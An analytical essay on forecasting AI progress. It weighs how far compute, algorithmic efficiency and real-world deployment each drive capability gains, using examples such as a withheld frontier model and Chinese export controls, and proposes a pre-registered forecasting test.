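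If AI had to learn from wide use, a company that kept its best model to itself should find its next one harder to improve. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 was something like a test of this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own capability index, but was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. To decide between the two, Todd suggested checking the model's 80% time horizon, which should be about six hours if Anthropic's index was right, and METR measured half that.

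Anthropic built Mythos, the most capable model of its time, before most people could use it, which shows that a company need not release a model widely to make it good. Deployment may still matter, because Mythos depended on earlier models that millions of people had used and paid for. Revenue pays for chips, and Todd found that revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large, and Todd thought an unusually large training run was one of the two most likely explanations for its jump in capability.

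Lifland and colleagues use a relationship that shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Revenue at the leading company has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The same pattern would appear if better models earned more money, if more money bought better models, or if both happened.

Comparing the best unreleased model with the best public one also introduces selection bias, because companies hold back models that are unusually capable. The unreleased model will often perform better whatever causes progress. A researcher should instead compare how fast a company's models improve before and after it stops releasing them, but this requires internal scores that companies usually withhold.

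A restriction imposed from outside the company would make a cleaner experiment than one the company chose itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic did not choose the timing, so if its models improved more slowly afterwards, that would be some evidence that use helps models improve. But American customers kept their access, so a test would need to establish how much use Anthropic lost, and for how long.

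### Chinese developers and chip controls

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so China's progress is a rough test of how far good methods can replace hardware. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI compute. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the American ones.

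To see what hardware would predict, suppose that a leading Chinese developer trains with an eighth of its American rivals' compute and has equally good methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the Chinese developer should be behind by

*12 × log(8) ÷ log(15) = 9 months*

A four-month gap corresponds to only a 2.5-fold difference in effective compute. The Chinese developer would have to use its chips about three times as efficiently as the Americans to account for the rest.

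That conclusion depends heavily on the index's estimate of a four-month gap. Lifland and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too low, because it implies that a Chinese model should have matched Mythos Preview by August, and they think none had. If the true gap were eight months, the Chinese developer would need to be only about 1.3 times as efficient, and compute would explain almost all of the gap.

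Copying makes the comparison even harder, because a Chinese developer can read published research, study American models and train on their outputs, and so benefit from compute that its rivals paid for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves distilled models out of its estimates of algorithmic progress for this reason. A small gap between a leader and a follower shows that methods and abilities spread quickly. Testing whether China could have reached the same level first with so few chips would require a Chinese advance that no American company had already made.

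### Models trained with similar compute

Comparing models trained with the same amount of compute should be the most direct test of how much hardware matters. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models and found that differences in training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Among models from the major developers, compute explained 45%. In the full set, differences between companies explained 14% of the variation, and nearly half was specific to individual models.

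Even one company's models differ widely. After allowing for the developer and the release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. In their data a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a 41-fold difference raises them by

*0.79 × log₁₀(41) = 1.27*

That is enough to raise a score from 50% to 78%. Efficiency differed by a factor of 186 on a set of hard competition mathematics problems.

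If hardware alone determined progress, models trained with equal compute would not differ this much. But some of the difference comes from things other than algorithmic skill. Mertens and colleagues count only the compute used to train each model itself, so some small models look more efficient than they were because they were distilled from larger ones. Developers can also tune a model for a particular kind of exam, which may be why the spread was so wide in mathematics. Compute matters far more at the frontier, where methods vary less and the increase in compute was enormous.

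A cleaner comparison uses a family of models that share their methods and differ mainly in size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability extra compute buys, and attributes the rest of the field's progress to algorithms. The estimated rate of algorithmic improvement is about 5-fold a year using the first generation, 4-fold using the second, and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 (with a confidence interval from 7 to 50). Llama 3.1 gained less from each increase in compute, which leaves more of the field's progress attributed to algorithms. The choice of family therefore changes the estimate by up to a factor of five, and also changes how important hardware appears to be.

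### A test on data that nobody has seen

All of these comparisons use data that the researchers could look at before choosing their explanation. A fairer test would have forecasters write down their models in advance and wait. The simplest would predict ability in a field from hardware alone, and the others would add to it:

| Forecast | Formula for ability, *y* |
|---|---|
| Trend only | *y = a + s × t* |
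| Hardware | *y = a + b × log C* |
| Hardware and algorithms | *y = a + b × log C + c × log A* |
| Hardware, algorithms and deployment | *y = a + b × log C + c × log A + d × log U* |

Here *y* is the log-odds of success on the field's tasks, *t* is time, *C* is physical compute, *A* is the efficiency of methods and *U* is the amount of real work in the field that people do with AI. The straight-line trend is a baseline that a forecast using more information should beat. To test the strictest version of the hardware claim, forecasters would calculate *C* from chip prices, holding budgets constant.

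Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, *A*, as whatever improvement compute does not explain. Defined that way, *A* can fit any result, so the test would have to measure it independently, for instance by training small models with each year's methods before anyone sees the new scores.

Forecasters should submit two versions of each prediction. In the first, they would also have to predict compute, efficiency and deployment. In the second, the organisers would fill in the true values afterwards. If the forecast based on deployment did best only with the true values, deployment would matter to progress but would not help date AGI, because forecasters could not predict it. Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts gave Wright's law the advantage of true values by using actual production figures.

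The choice of fields matters as much as the formulas. Software is both easy to check and heavily used, so its rapid progress fits every explanation. The test needs fields in which those two features come apart:

| | People use AI heavily | People use AI little |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers are easy to check** | Programming | Formal mathematics |
| **Answers are hard to check** | Business reports and emails | Designing AI evaluations |

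If deployment makes models more capable, they should improve faster at business writing than at evaluation design, even though both are hard to check. If training methods matter more, models should improve faster at both programming and mathematics, regardless of how much people use them for either.

Mathematicians have already found a way to keep the tasks secret. For the second round of First Proof, ten researchers each contributed a question they had solved but not published, according to Nature. The organisers ran the models themselves and gave them no help, and 30 mathematicians checked the answers. Other professions could contribute finished but unpublished work in the same way, with graders who do not know whether a person or a machine produced each answer. Organisers of such tests should also settle the tasks and scoring before the first forecast, to avoid the problem of FrontierMath's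 corrections.

The forecasts could follow the method in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which estimates the best score that developers can reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute, then checks the estimate against open-weight models released later. Post-trained models are also better subjects for the forecasts than base models, because the best score after post-training rises consistently with compute, while a larger base model sometimes scores lower than a smaller one.

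The organisers could score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the hardware forecast gave 10% to the range in which a result fell and the fuller one gave 20%, the fuller one would score higher by ln(2), or about 0.69. Useless extra variables would usually lower a forecast's score, since they would make its predictions worse on new data. But results in different fields tend to jump together when a new generation of models arrives. Forty results from four generations would be closer to four independent observations than to forty, so a small lead would be weak evidence that one forecast is better.

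Companies would have to deposit their compute, staffing and usage figures with an independent body, which could publish them after a delay. Without those figures, the test could include only public models and would exclude the models that matter most to a forecast of AGI.

Even this test could not fully separate the effects of use from those of revenue, but an experiment could. A developer could train two copies of a model with equal compute and the same methods, giving only one of them records of AI's work in randomly selected occupations. Both copies would then attempt new tasks from employers that had supplied no data. If the copy with the records did much better in the selected occupations and no better in the others, deployment would be providing something the laboratory lacked. If it did better in every occupation, a modest amount of real work might be enough for all of them.

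*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute AGI requires is the hard part of forecasting it, and that Cotra got this estimate seriously wrong. Alexander instead blames her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Either error would make the forecast date too late, so forecasters cannot tell from the date alone which one occurred. To distinguish them, forecasters could state in advance how much compute an AI system would need to reach each of several milestones short of AGI, such as doing a particular job unaided for a month. These tests would not show what level of ability counts as AGI.

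How long the test must run depends on when the inputs stop growing together. Under the spending plans that Whitfill and colleagues used, growth in compute slows after about 2028. A test that ended before then could easily fail to separate the explanations, and one that ran until 2030 would end after several forecasters expect AGI to exist.
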